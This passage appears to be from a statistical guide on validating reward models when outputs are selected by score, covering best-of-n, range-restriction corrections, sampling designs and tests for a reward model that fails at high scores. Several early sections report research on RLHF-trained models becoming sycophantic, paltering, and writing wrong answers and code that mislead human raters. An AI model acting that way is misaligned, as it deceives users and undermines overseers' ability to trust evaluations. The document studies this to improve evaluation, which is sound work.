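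Suppose a quarter of the variance that raters agree on in the running example comes from shared bias, and the reward model has learned quality and bias in those proportions. Best-of-16 still raises the average rating by 1.06 standard deviations, but about 0.27 of that comes from bias rather than quality. No measure of agreement would reveal this, because the reward model and the raters share the same bias.

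Training can make such a bias matter more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this happens with answers that agree with a user's false beliefs. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model against a reward model fitted to human judgements. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training then makes agreement more common, even when the user is wrong.

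*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a similar effect. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### The 2024 experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using language models that are now far out of date. They asked whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs,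 the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct and ten minutes for a program, and didn't know whether each output came from the model before or after training. Training made them approve outputs more often in all three experiments but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct.

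| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, raters judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote, and the code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

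The programming reward would have looked good in an ordinary validation. It correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, almost as well as the raters' judgements correlated with one another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the raters' judgements less well than the reward did, at 0.49.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. It reports that neither reward model received the passage, so neither could assess whether an answer was correct. The language model being trained received only the opening of each passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. With these inputs, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

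They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they used the newer model and prompts but kept the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

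The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source either. That is a reasonable description of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the language model should lack the passage too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training misleads people, and its effect sizes are probably too large.

But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they dispute why the trained model wrote misleading answers, not whether the raters believed them. The same group of raters became much less accurate when the outputs changed, so a developer can't assume that raters who judged typical outputs well will judge a trained model's outputs equally well. Where someone can check the answers, the developer can use a checked sample to test whether the raters are still accurate.

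### One judge and two panels

Who rates the outputs can matter more than how consistent the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had produced from the same 100 news articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had the language model Qwen2.5-32B score every summary and compared its scores with each panel's average ratings.

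| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge agreed moderately well with the experts and hardly at all with the crowdworkers. As judge size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

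The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't answering at random. Their average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79. Correcting for rating error therefore changes the judge's correlations little. On coherence, the correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts and stays at 0.03 with the crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary covered, but not detectably on which system wrote it. This makes the ratings nearly useless for comparing systems, however reliable they are. For a reward model, the equivalent would be raters who respond to the prompt rather than the answer. Their ratings could be highly reliable across prompts and still not help to choose among answers to the same prompt.

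Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and it's unclear from the study why the two panels differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which may have raised their agreement. The data also come from a single benchmark, because few others publish separate ratings from two panels for the same items. Still, the result is a clear reason to use the same panel for typical and selected outputs. If crowdworkers rate the typical outputs and experts rate the selected ones, a change in agreement may come entirely from the change of raters.

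### Sorting outputs by how much raters agree

A developer might try to avoid noisy ratings by measuring accuracy separately on outputs that raters agree about and outputs they dispute. Using the same ratings both to sort the outputs and to measure agreement creates a new selection effect.

Suppose three equally good raters label answers as good or bad, and a developer keeps only the answers on which the first two disagree. The third rater must agree with exactly one of them on each of these answers, and so seems to fit the panel better than the first two, who never agree with each other. This happens only because the developer didn't use the third rater's labels to choose the answers. A reward model or a language model judge has the same advantage.

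He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in published comparisons between judges and people. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On code summaries whose adequacy all three raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the human raters' agreement was close to zero. GPT-4-turbo's agreement exceeded a comparable human baseline by 0.43 in both languages.

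The researchers then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used only the other two raters' scores to decide which summaries were disputed. This rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions. The judge's apparent advantage was therefore no greater than that of an ordinary rater whose scores were not used to identify the disputed summaries.

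Some comparisons are also unfair to human raters because they measure the judge's agreement with an average rating but each person's agreement with other individuals. In one case, GPT-4 and six people rated how well 200 disputed descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with the median of the six raters was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was small enough to be chance. The difference shrank to 0.03 when three raters sorted the descriptions and the other three supplied the ratings for the comparison.

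Keeping only outputs on which raters agree, by contrast, makes the raters look more reliable than they are. Narayanan notes that the published HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, which developers use for reward models, include only the three ratings that agree most closely out of as many as five for each answer. A rater ceiling calculated from those ratings will be too high, so a reward model will seem further below the ceiling than it really is.

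## Which outputs to have rated

A developer who can pay for about a thousand human ratings has to choose which outputs to have rated, because it can generate and score far more than people can rate. If it chooses poorly, it can miss a real decline however careful the raters are.

### A random sample of typical outputs

The simplest design is to draw outputs at random from the language model and have people rate all of them. This gives an unbiased estimate of the reward model's accuracy on typical outputs, but it includes few of the highest-scoring ones. A random sample of 800 outputs contains about eight from the top 1 per cent of scores, and getting 200 from that group takes about 20,000 ratings.

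Eight ratings are enough to detect a severe failure. In the running example, where scores and ratings correlate at 0.6, the top 1 per cent should have an average rating 1.60 standard deviations above the typical average. The average of eight such ratings has a standard error of about 0.29. The developer would therefore notice if the top outputs were only of average quality, but not if a flattening of the line relating ratings to scores had lowered their average from 1.60 to 1.30.

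A random sample can also yield an estimate for best-of-n. As in the formula for V(n), each output's rating is weighted by nqⁿ⁻¹, where q is the share of typical outputs that it outscores. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, finding q by generating extra answers to the same prompt. These extra answers need scores but no ratings.

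The estimate is right on average, but it becomes much less precise as n grows, because a few high-scoring outputs get most of the weight. N ratings of typical outputs give only about as much precision as N(2n − 1)/n² ratings of winners. Schweisthal and colleagues had one labelled answer to each of 3,973 school maths problems, which at n = 256 is equivalent to about 31 rated winners. With the OASST reward model, the 95 per cent intervals for the winners' accuracy were 63 to 73 percentage points wide.

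Predicting each answer's correctness from its score, and using the labels to correct the predictions, narrowed the intervals to 22 to 36 points wide. These intervals contained the true value only 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Estimates from the predictions alone were wrong by 2 to 10 points, and their very narrow intervals never contained the true value.

### Sampling by score band

A developer can cover the top-scoring answers with far fewer ratings by sampling them at a higher rate and recording that rate. Suppose the developer generates 200 answers to each of 100 prompts and ranks each prompt's answers by reward model score. People rate eight answers per prompt, two drawn at random from each of four score bands. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that typical answers have the same average rating on every prompt.

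| Score band within each prompt | Answers | Rated | Chance of a rating | Weight | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Next 9% | 1,800 | 200 | 1 in 9 | 9 | 0.99 |
| Next 40% | 8,000 | 200 | 1 in 40 | 40 | 0.34 |
| Bottom 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 50 | 50 | −0.48 |

Each rated answer gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being rated, so it also stands for the unrated answers in its band. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The weighted average over all four bands is (1 × 1.60 + 9 × 0.99 + 40 × 0.34 − 50 × 0.48) / 100, which is 0, the average for typical answers. For a developer who keeps the top tenth of answers, the same ratings give an average of (1 × 1.60 + 9 × 0.99) / 10, or 1.05. Using the weights in the means, variances and covariance also gives the correlations.

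| Figure | All ratings counted equally | Ratings weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, all answers | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Correlation, all answers | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Mean rating, top tenth | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Correlation, top tenth | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Apart from sampling error, the weighted figures are the true ones. Range enhancement makes the unweighted correlations too high.

For best-of-n, the developer multiplies each weight by nqⁿ⁻¹. The next table compares how many ratings of actual winners the two designs are worth.

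| Draws per winner (n) | 800 ratings at random | 800 ratings by score band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 480 |
| 4 | 350 | 370 |
| 16 | 97 | 300 |
| 64 | 25 | 190 |

Sampling by band thus costs some precision on typical outputs and gains a great deal on selected ones.

The method works even if the reward model is bad. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which divides outputs by a model's reported confidence, points out that the confidence only sorts them into groups. The estimate is valid because of the random sampling within each group and the weights. Without random sampling, if people rated 800 of 20,000 answers and judged 600 correct, the share of correct answers among all 20,000 could be anything from 3 to 99 per cent.

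Weights can't account for an output that had no chance of being rated. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), on classifying administrative texts, sampled all 71 of the largest research grants and commitments, gave most other texts a known chance of selection, and lists 391 texts that had no chance. Pairwise accuracy can have the same gap. Each pair's weight is 1 divided by the chance that both answers have ratings. If people rated only one answer per band, the sample would contain no pairs from within a band, which are the hardest to order.

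### How many ratings each band should get

Neyman allocation, the textbook rule, makes the number of ratings in each band proportional to the band's size times the standard deviation of its ratings. This gives the most precise overall average. But the standard deviations in the example are nearly equal, so the rule would give the top 1 per cent about eight of the 800 ratings, no more than a random sample would. A developer who cares about selected outputs has to give the top band more ratings than the rule does.

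The rule also requires an estimate of the spread of human ratings before anyone has collected them. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tried estimating it from an automatic scorer's confidence, using 19 question-answering systems and people's judgements of whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with allocating ratings in proportion to band size, this allocation reduced the squared error of the overall average for 13 systems, by up to 49.5 per cent, but increased it by 71.7 per cent for one system. The scorer was almost certain about that system's highest-scoring answers, so the rule cut their ratings from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77 per cent of those answers. If a reward model is overconfident about its highest-scoring outputs, this method would likewise direct raters away from its mistakes.

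On three sets of human preferences, drawing the sample without using the scores gave a squared error 7 to 62 per cent higher than sampling proportionally from ten score bands. Using the scores again afterwards to adjust the estimate added little, as even the best fixed linear adjustment would have removed only another 1 to 5 per cent of the error.

Such adjustments would help even less among winners. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests combining a judge's scores with human ratings if the squared correlation between them is at least 0.4, and not using the scores if it is below 0.2. In the running example, the squared correlation is 0.36 among typical answers and 0.14 among best-of-16 winners.

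### A ladder of selection strengths

A more direct design is to run best-of-n at several values of n, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and have people rate the winners. At n = 1, the winners are a random sample of typical outputs. Because prompts have different baselines, the developer needs several winners per prompt at each value of n, each from a new batch of draws. Four winners make six pairs, and their scores also give the spread ratio u.

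With 50 prompts and four winners at each step, this takes 200 ratings per step, or 1,000 in total, and 1,364 draws per prompt, three quarters of them for the last step. A developer can save draws by generating one pool of answers per prompt and treating subsets of it as batches. *WebGPT* (2021), on a language model that answers questions by searching the web, estimated best-of-n results this way. But the subsets overlap, so two winners are often the same answer. In a pool of 256, for example, the highest-scoring answer wins a quarter of all batches of 64. The method is therefore better for estimating average ratings than pairwise accuracy.

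The WebGPT researchers also replaced human raters with a second reward model, trained on separate data. Up to n = 64, its scores predicted human preferences well. At larger n, they expected it to be too optimistic because selection would exploit the second model's errors as well. Human ratings are therefore most needed at the largest values of n.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, labelled all 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, or 25,600 in total. They could afford this because GPT-4 did the rating, for $199. They found that curves based on only the best answer to each prompt were unstable, and that using the second-best answer instead changed the results significantly. They therefore divide the average quality of a top share of the answers by the average quality of all answers, so that 1 means no better than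 a random choice. This measure is more stable, but it can hide a fault among the very highest-ranked answers.

The ladder needs no weights, and it can include whatever else happens to an answer before a user sees it, such as a safety filter or an editor who sometimes overrules the score. Sampling by band can't easily account for those steps, because the developer rarely knows the chance that an answer gets through them. Neither design covers answers that the original model rarely writes.

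### Outputs from training checkpoints

Weighting can't make up for that gap after training. If training only reweights the original answers and raises their mean score by three standard deviations, about 8,100 ratings of original answers would be only as informative as one rating of the trained model's answers.

The developer therefore has to save checkpoints of the language model at intervals during training and collect ratings of each checkpoint's outputs. These outputs should be a random sample. Picking the highest-scoring outputs would add a second selection to the one training has already made, and the developer couldn't tell which selection had weakened the agreement between scores and ratings. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint and mixing all the outputs in one batch keeps a shift in the raters' standards from looking like a change in the model.

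Ten checkpoints with 200 ratings each require 2,000 ratings, and a new training run requires new ones. A second reward model, like the one Bai and colleagues used, can score every checkpoint without human help. Its scores can help people choose where to collect human ratings, but they can't replace those ratings.

Chen and colleagues object to judging a reward model by the language model it trains, because training takes lengthy tuning, one run may not represent others, and the penalty for moving away from the original model can hide a bad reward model. These are good reasons not to compare many reward models this way. They matter much less to a developer who has already chosen a reward model and wants to know when to stop training.

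### An unscreened group in live use

People can rate a rejected answer at any time, but a developer can learn what a user does with an answer, such as whether code works in the user's own project, only if the product shows it. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject. The developer can use the Army Air Forces' solution and let some low-scoring answers through.

For example, a product that normally shows the best-of-16 winner could show one of the sixteen at random for 2 per cent of requests. In the running example, the answers to these requests would be 1.06 standard deviations worse on average, which lowers the average over all requests by about 0.02 standard deviations. Every 50,000 requests would give 1,000 typical outputs, with real users' reactions to them.

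Psychologists disagree about whether testing an unscreened group is worthwhile. In *Pilot Selection Methods*, Carretta and Ree (2000) cite Damos's argument that uncorrected correlations are the most accurate because no organisation tests completely unscreened people. They reply with the results from the wartime pilots. Damos's objection has little force for reward models, which score unscreened outputs every time they run.

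The live group has no ratings for answers that a safety filter has blocked, since the product shouldn't show them. Users who leave a rating may also differ from those who don't. Randomly chosen answers rarely score near the top, so this design complements the ladder rather than replacing it.

### When only selected outputs have ratings

Sometimes a developer has ratings only for selected outputs and can't collect more. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, treat this as a missing-data problem, in which every output has a score but the rejected outputs have no ratings.

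One method they test is multiple imputation. It fills in each missing rating with a value taken from the fitted relationship plus random scatter, then calculates the correlation. It repeats this several times, here 20, and averages the correlations. Leaving out the scatter would put every filled-in rating exactly on the fitted line and make the correlation too high. The other method, full-information maximum likelihood, finds the averages, spreads and correlations that make all the recorded scores and ratings most probable, without filling in any missing ratings.

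Both assume that ratings are "missing at random". Whether an output is rated may depend on its score, but among outputs with the same recorded data, it can't depend on what the rating would be. Best-of-n meets this condition if the developer has kept the scores.

Pfaffel and colleagues compared these methods with the Thorndike corrections in simulated groups of 500 applicants. The table gives the standard deviation of the errors in the estimated correlation.

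| Share selected | Direct selection, Thorndike | Direct selection, imputation | Indirect selection, Thorndike | Indirect selection, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.168 | 0.126 |
| 30% | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.038 |

Maximum likelihood did about as well as imputation. The newer methods are more precise for indirect selection but have no real advantage for direct selection. Pfaffel and colleagues advise against any correction when employers select fewer than 30 per cent of applicants, and best-of-16 keeps only 6 per cent of outputs. But when 10 per cent were selected, their simulations had only 50 people with ratings, and a developer with thousands of rated outputs would get much smaller random errors.

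More ratings don't help if the assumed relationship is wrong. The simulations used normal distributions, so the relationship was always a straight line. *An improved correction for range restricted correlations* (2016) reports that the standard correction can be off by as much as 0.2 under moderate to strict selection, and offers a procedure that works better when the relationship is curved or the scatter around it is unequal.

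A more basic limitation for reward models is that imputation extends the pattern among rated outputs to unrated ones, so it can't detect a change in that pattern. A developer who has ratings of typical outputs and imputes the missing ratings for the highest-scoring ones assumes there is no real decline in accuracy there.

### Selection on something unrecorded

The missing-at-random assumption fails if the selection used information that nobody saved. Suppose an editor reads every answer, adds the score to their impression of the answer, both in standard deviations, and keeps the answers whose sum is above average. The impression is unrelated to the score, but it correlates at 0.5 with the part of the rating that the score doesn't predict.

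Low-scoring answers are then kept only if the editor liked them, so they are better than most answers with the same score. In the running example, an extra standard deviation of score adds 0.6 to the rating at every score level. Among the kept answers, it appears to add about 0.35 near the average score and 0.55 two standard deviations higher. This apparent steepening could hide a real flattening at high scores.

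The economist James Heckman devised a two-step correction for such cases. The first step is a probit model, which estimates each output's chance of selection as Φ(z), where z depends on the recorded data. The second step fits the ratings of the kept outputs to

average rating = a + b × score + c × φ(z)/Φ(z).

The last fraction is large for outputs that were unlikely to be kept, and c measures how strongly the unrecorded reasons for keeping an output are related to its rating. The method assumes that the unrecorded influences on selection and on ratings are jointly normal.

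In practice, the Heckman correction also needs a variable that affects selection but not the rating. In the editor example, z is the score, so the extra term is another curve in the score. Nobody can tell from the data whether the editor caused a bend or it was already in the reward model's own line. If the developer had assigned answers at random to strict and lenient editors, the difference between the editors would make it possible to tell. Without such a variable, the correction relies only on the assumption of normality, which Method Atlas' *Heckman selection model* describes as fragile.

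*Is the Magic Still There*, a review of published uses, found that most studies had applied the correction wrongly, for example by miscalculating the extra term. It also stresses that the method suits only one kind of selection. Pfaffel and colleagues simulated only selection on recorded variables, so their results don't lessen these concerns. If the rejected answers still exist, paying for a few hundred ratings of them is more reliable than any of these models.

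### Blinding the raters

Raters who know an answer's score may be influenced by it. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, and the pilots' service records omitted their test scores to prevent it. Suppose raters in the running example add 0.2 to a rating for every standard deviation of score. The correlation then rises from 0.60 to 0.71 among typical answers, and from 0.38 to 0.48 among best-of-16 winners. If raters saw the scores only for the winners, the correlation would appear to fall from 0.60 to 0.48 instead of to 0.38.

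Even with the scores hidden, raters can tell which answers the reward model preferred if the screen lists them in order of score or marks one as the winner. The developer should shuffle the answers, remove any winner label, and hide which step of the ladder or which checkpoint each answer came from.

### Separate labels for tuning and validation

A reward model's measured accuracy will be too high if the labels used to measure it were also used to train or choose the model. Suppose ten reward models all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and a developer picks the one that does best on 500 pairs. If their errors are independent, the chosen model's measured accuracy on those pairs will be about 73 per cent on average. This is best-of-10 selection applied to reward models, and on new pairs the chosen model's accuracy will average 70 per cent.

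*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies the same bias in judges whose scores for the same answer vary randomly. If sixteen answers are equally good, the winner has the highest score only by chance, so that score overstates its quality. Scoring the winner again and using only the new score removes the bias. Shah and Li also prove that, without further assumptions, a fixed set of scores allows an unbiased estimate only if the selection leaves at least one score per candidate unused.

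Developers often don't keep the labels they use for tuning separate from those they use for validation. Arawjo notes that tools for building language model judges rarely separate the two. Choosing n, setting a score threshold and deciding when to stop training all count as tuning, so the labels used for them can't then be used for validation.

The split should be by prompt, because answers to the same prompt have much in common. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers by the quality of the answers each one kept on half the prompts, then measured that quality on the other half. Choosing this way, rather than by pairwise accuracy, gained 0.040 rating points. Carretta and Ree point out that both halves still come from a single sample and share its peculiarities. Ratings collected later, on new prompts, are a stricter test.

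Leftover training labels may also be unsuitable because some developers choose which pairs to label by active learning, in which an algorithm selects the pairs whose labels are likely to improve the model most. The method in Zhao and Jun's *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, selects pairs that are nearly tied. A reward model will be much less accurate on those pairs than on typical ones, and weighting can't correct this if clearer pairs had no chance of being labeled.

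The last table compares the designs, with costs based on 200 ratings for each group of interest.

| Design | Population covered | Label cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of typical outputs | One language model's ordinary outputs | 20,000 to get 200 from the top 1% | The highest scores, in any affordable sample |
| Sample by score band, with weights | The same outputs, at every score | 800 for four bands | Faults rarer than the top band; outputs of a trained model |
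| Ladder of best-of-n winners | Winners at each strength tested | 1,000 for five steps | Selection stronger than the last step; outputs of a trained model |
| Training checkpoints | Outputs of one training run as it proceeds | 2,000 for ten checkpoints | Other training runs; rare faults within a checkpoint |
| Unscreened group in live use | Real requests, including low-scoring answers | 200, plus worse answers for some users | Answers too risky to show; the highest scores |
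| Existing ratings of selected outputs, with a statistical model | Typical outputs, by extrapolation | None | Any change in the link between score and rating outside the rated range |

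## Telling a real decline from a smaller range

A developer who has human ratings of both typical and selected outputs can test whether the reward model's agreement with those ratings is lower on the selected outputs than their narrower spread of scores can explain. The tests are easiest to follow with two invented reward models, one of which has a fault at high scores.

### Two reward models with the same typical correlation

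The straight reward model is the one from the running example, with a slope of 0.6 and a scatter of 0.8.

With the flat-topped reward model, the average rating rises slightly faster, by 0.61, until the score is two standard deviations above average. Beyond that point, the average rating stays at 1.23. The scatter is again about 0.8.

Only 2.3 per cent of typical outputs score high enough to reach the flat part. Both reward models therefore have a correlation of 0.60 among typical outputs, and their pairwise accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point. The two models differ much more among best-of-n winners.

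| Draws per winner (n) | Correlation, straight | Correlation, flat-topped | Mean rating, straight | Mean rating, flat-topped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 1.23 |

With best-of-16, the straight reward model's correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.38, and range restriction accounts for the whole fall. The flat-topped model's correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.24. Range restriction accounts for 0.22 of that fall, and the remaining 0.14 is real decline.

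### Predicted and observed agreement

The most direct test compares the observed correlation among the winners with the one the restriction formula predicts. For best-of-16, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.38 if the correlation among typical outputs is 0.60.

Suppose the developer has ratings of 400 typical outputs and 400 winners. The winners' correlation has a standard error of about 0.043. The predicted correlation also depends on an estimate, and its standard error is about 0.027. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.05. The flat-topped reward model's shortfall of 0.14 is nearly three times that, which is good evidence of a real decline. Sampling error alone could easily produce a shortfall of 0.05.

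For pairwise accuracy, the developer can run a simulation that doesn't assume the winners' scores are normally distributed. The developer takes each winner's actual score, uses the line fitted to typical outputs to predict its rating, and adds a residual drawn at random from the typical outputs. The results are ratings the winners could have received if scores predicted ratings as well for them as for typical outputs. Repeating this a thousand times, each time resampling the typical data and refitting the line, gives a range of accuracies to compare with the observed one.

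Medical statisticians use a similar method when they test a model that predicts patients' outcomes at a new hospital. They measure the model's c-statistic. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, compare the observed c-statistic with the one the model would have among the new patients if its predicted probabilities were exactly right.

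In one of their simulations, the new patients varied less and the model was as valid as before. The c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the calculation predicted 0.88 to 0.89. In another, the link between predictor and outcome was a third weaker but the patients varied more. The c-statistic stayed at 0.92 when it should have risen to 0.96, so someone who looked only for a drop would have missed this decline.

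The method was also applied to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its c-statistic was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it. In one later study it was 0.68, close to the 0.69 predicted from the narrower range of patients. In another it was slightly higher, at 0.69, but well below the 0.77 predicted because the patients there varied much more. Training against a reward model could hide a similar decline if it widens the spread of scores.

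A developer with only pairwise preferences can make the same prediction from the Bradley–Terry formula, by averaging the predicted accuracy over the score gaps among the selected pairs. This assumes that the probabilities are right for typical pairs, so the developer should check that first. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes the usual check, regressing the observed outcomes on the model's predictions. A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average, and a slope below 1 means the outcomes change less with the predictions than they should. For a reward model, the evidence of real decline is a lower slope among selected pairs than among typical ones, even if the typical slope isn't 1.

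### Does the same line fit at the top?

Because selection on the score leaves the regression line and the scatter unchanged, a developer can compare the lines directly, with no correction. Let W be 1 for winners and 0 for typical outputs, and fit all the ratings together:

rating = a + b × score + c × W + d × W × score + residual.

If the reward model is as good at the top as elsewhere, c and d are both zero and the residuals have the same spread in both groups. With the flat-topped reward model, the slope is 0.60 among typical outputs and 0.37 among best-of-16 winners, so d is −0.23. The line is flatter among the winners, but the scatter around it is the same, with a residual spread of 0.80 in both groups.

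Here c is the difference between the two lines at a score of 0, where there are almost no winners, so its value of +0.36 does not show an improvement. If the developer first subtracts the winners' mean score from every score, c becomes the difference at a typical winning score, which is about −0.05. A joint test of c and d gives the same result either way.

The regression is more informative than a comparison of correlations because it estimates slope and scatter separately. In a correlation, a flatter slope and smaller scatter can cancel out. The regression also works with ratings from several score bands or values of n, and it shows which way the line bends.

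The developer can look for a bend without dividing outputs into two groups by adding the term h × max(0, score − k), which is zero below a chosen score k and lets the slope change above it. For the flat-topped reward model with k at 2, h is −0.61, which cancels the slope measured below 2 and leaves the line flat above it. The developer should choose k before seeing the ratings, since trying many values and keeping the most striking result will find a bend in random noise. The square of the score is a simpler term, but it responds to both ends of the range, so it can also show curvature when a reward model is unusually good or bad at ranking poor answers.

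Tests of this kind need a lot of data. The term d is an interaction, and Newsom (2024), in course notes on regression, describes interaction tests as notoriously low in power. The slope for winners is also hard to estimate because their scores cover a narrow range. Detecting the drop from 0.60 to 0.37 with 80 per cent power takes about 420 ratings each of typical outputs and winners, only slightly fewer than the 470 each needed to detect the same fault with the correlation test.

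Psychologists had this problem when they asked whether higher ability still helps among people who already have plenty of it. Earlier studies had found a linear relationship between ability and performance, but according to Arneson, Sackett and Beatty's *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, they were not sensitive enough to detect a departure from that line at the top. The paper used four much larger datasets. One covered more than 150,000 students at 110 colleges and another more than 5,000 soldiers, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* reports. Performance kept rising with ability in all four, and the relationship was commonly stronger at the top than at the bottom.

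That result is reassuring about admission tests, but it is weak evidence about reward models. Unlike the admission tests, a reward model can be applied to outputs that were generated by searching for high scores, and it may have to learn what a good output looks like from a dataset with few good outputs in it.

The regression test also assumes that the outputs were selected using the score itself. Dunbar and Linn simulated indirect selection with a linear underlying relationship. The slope for predicting performance from test scores still fell from 0.60 to 0.53 among the top half and 0.41 among the top tenth. If a different reward model chose the outputs, the developer should include that model's score in the regression too.

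### Comparing the gain with the forecast

A third test uses only average ratings. The developer compares the winners' mean rating at each n with the gain that the typical line predicts.

At n = 4, the two reward models give the same result, and at n = 16 the flat-topped one falls short by only 0.05. The gap grows to 0.20 at n = 64 and 0.46 at n = 256. A fault can therefore lower agreement among the winners well before it reduces quality much. In the table, best-of-16 achieves 96 per cent of the expected gain, although the winners' correlation is more than a third lower than expected.

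Could a developer forecast the bend without rating any winners? Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a way to do this for gentle exponential reweighting. If d is now the KL divergence from the original outputs, the gain in average rating is approximately

A√d + Bd.

With ratings measured in standard deviations, A is √2 times the correlation between score and rating. B measures the initial curvature. If Z is the score in standard deviations from its mean and J is the rating minus its mean, then B = mean(JZ²) − ⅔ × mean(JZ) × mean(Z³). The subtracted term adjusts for scores with a long tail on one side.

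Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore produce different gains, because they have the same A but different values of B. In the example, A is 0.85 for both, while B is zero for the straight reward model and −0.033 for the flat-topped one.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the items in four sets of human-rated texts and predicted the gain on the rest. At the largest distance they tested, 0.10 nats, including B reduced the average error by 8 to 44 per cent. That is only about half the distance of best-of-2, which is 0.19 nats. Choi and colleagues say the method shouldn't be used for stronger selection without separate checks.

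In the example, detecting a B of −0.033 would take about 9,000 ratings of typical outputs, because so few of them lie on the flat part. About 100 ratings of best-of-64 winners would reveal the same fault.

For a trained model, the forecast should start from the mean score the model reached, not from its KL divergence. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model against one reward model and used a second reward model in place of human raters. The gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence. Part of such a shortfall can come from the training method, so the shortfall alone is not evidence that the reward model is less accurate on the highest-scoring outputs.

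### How many ratings

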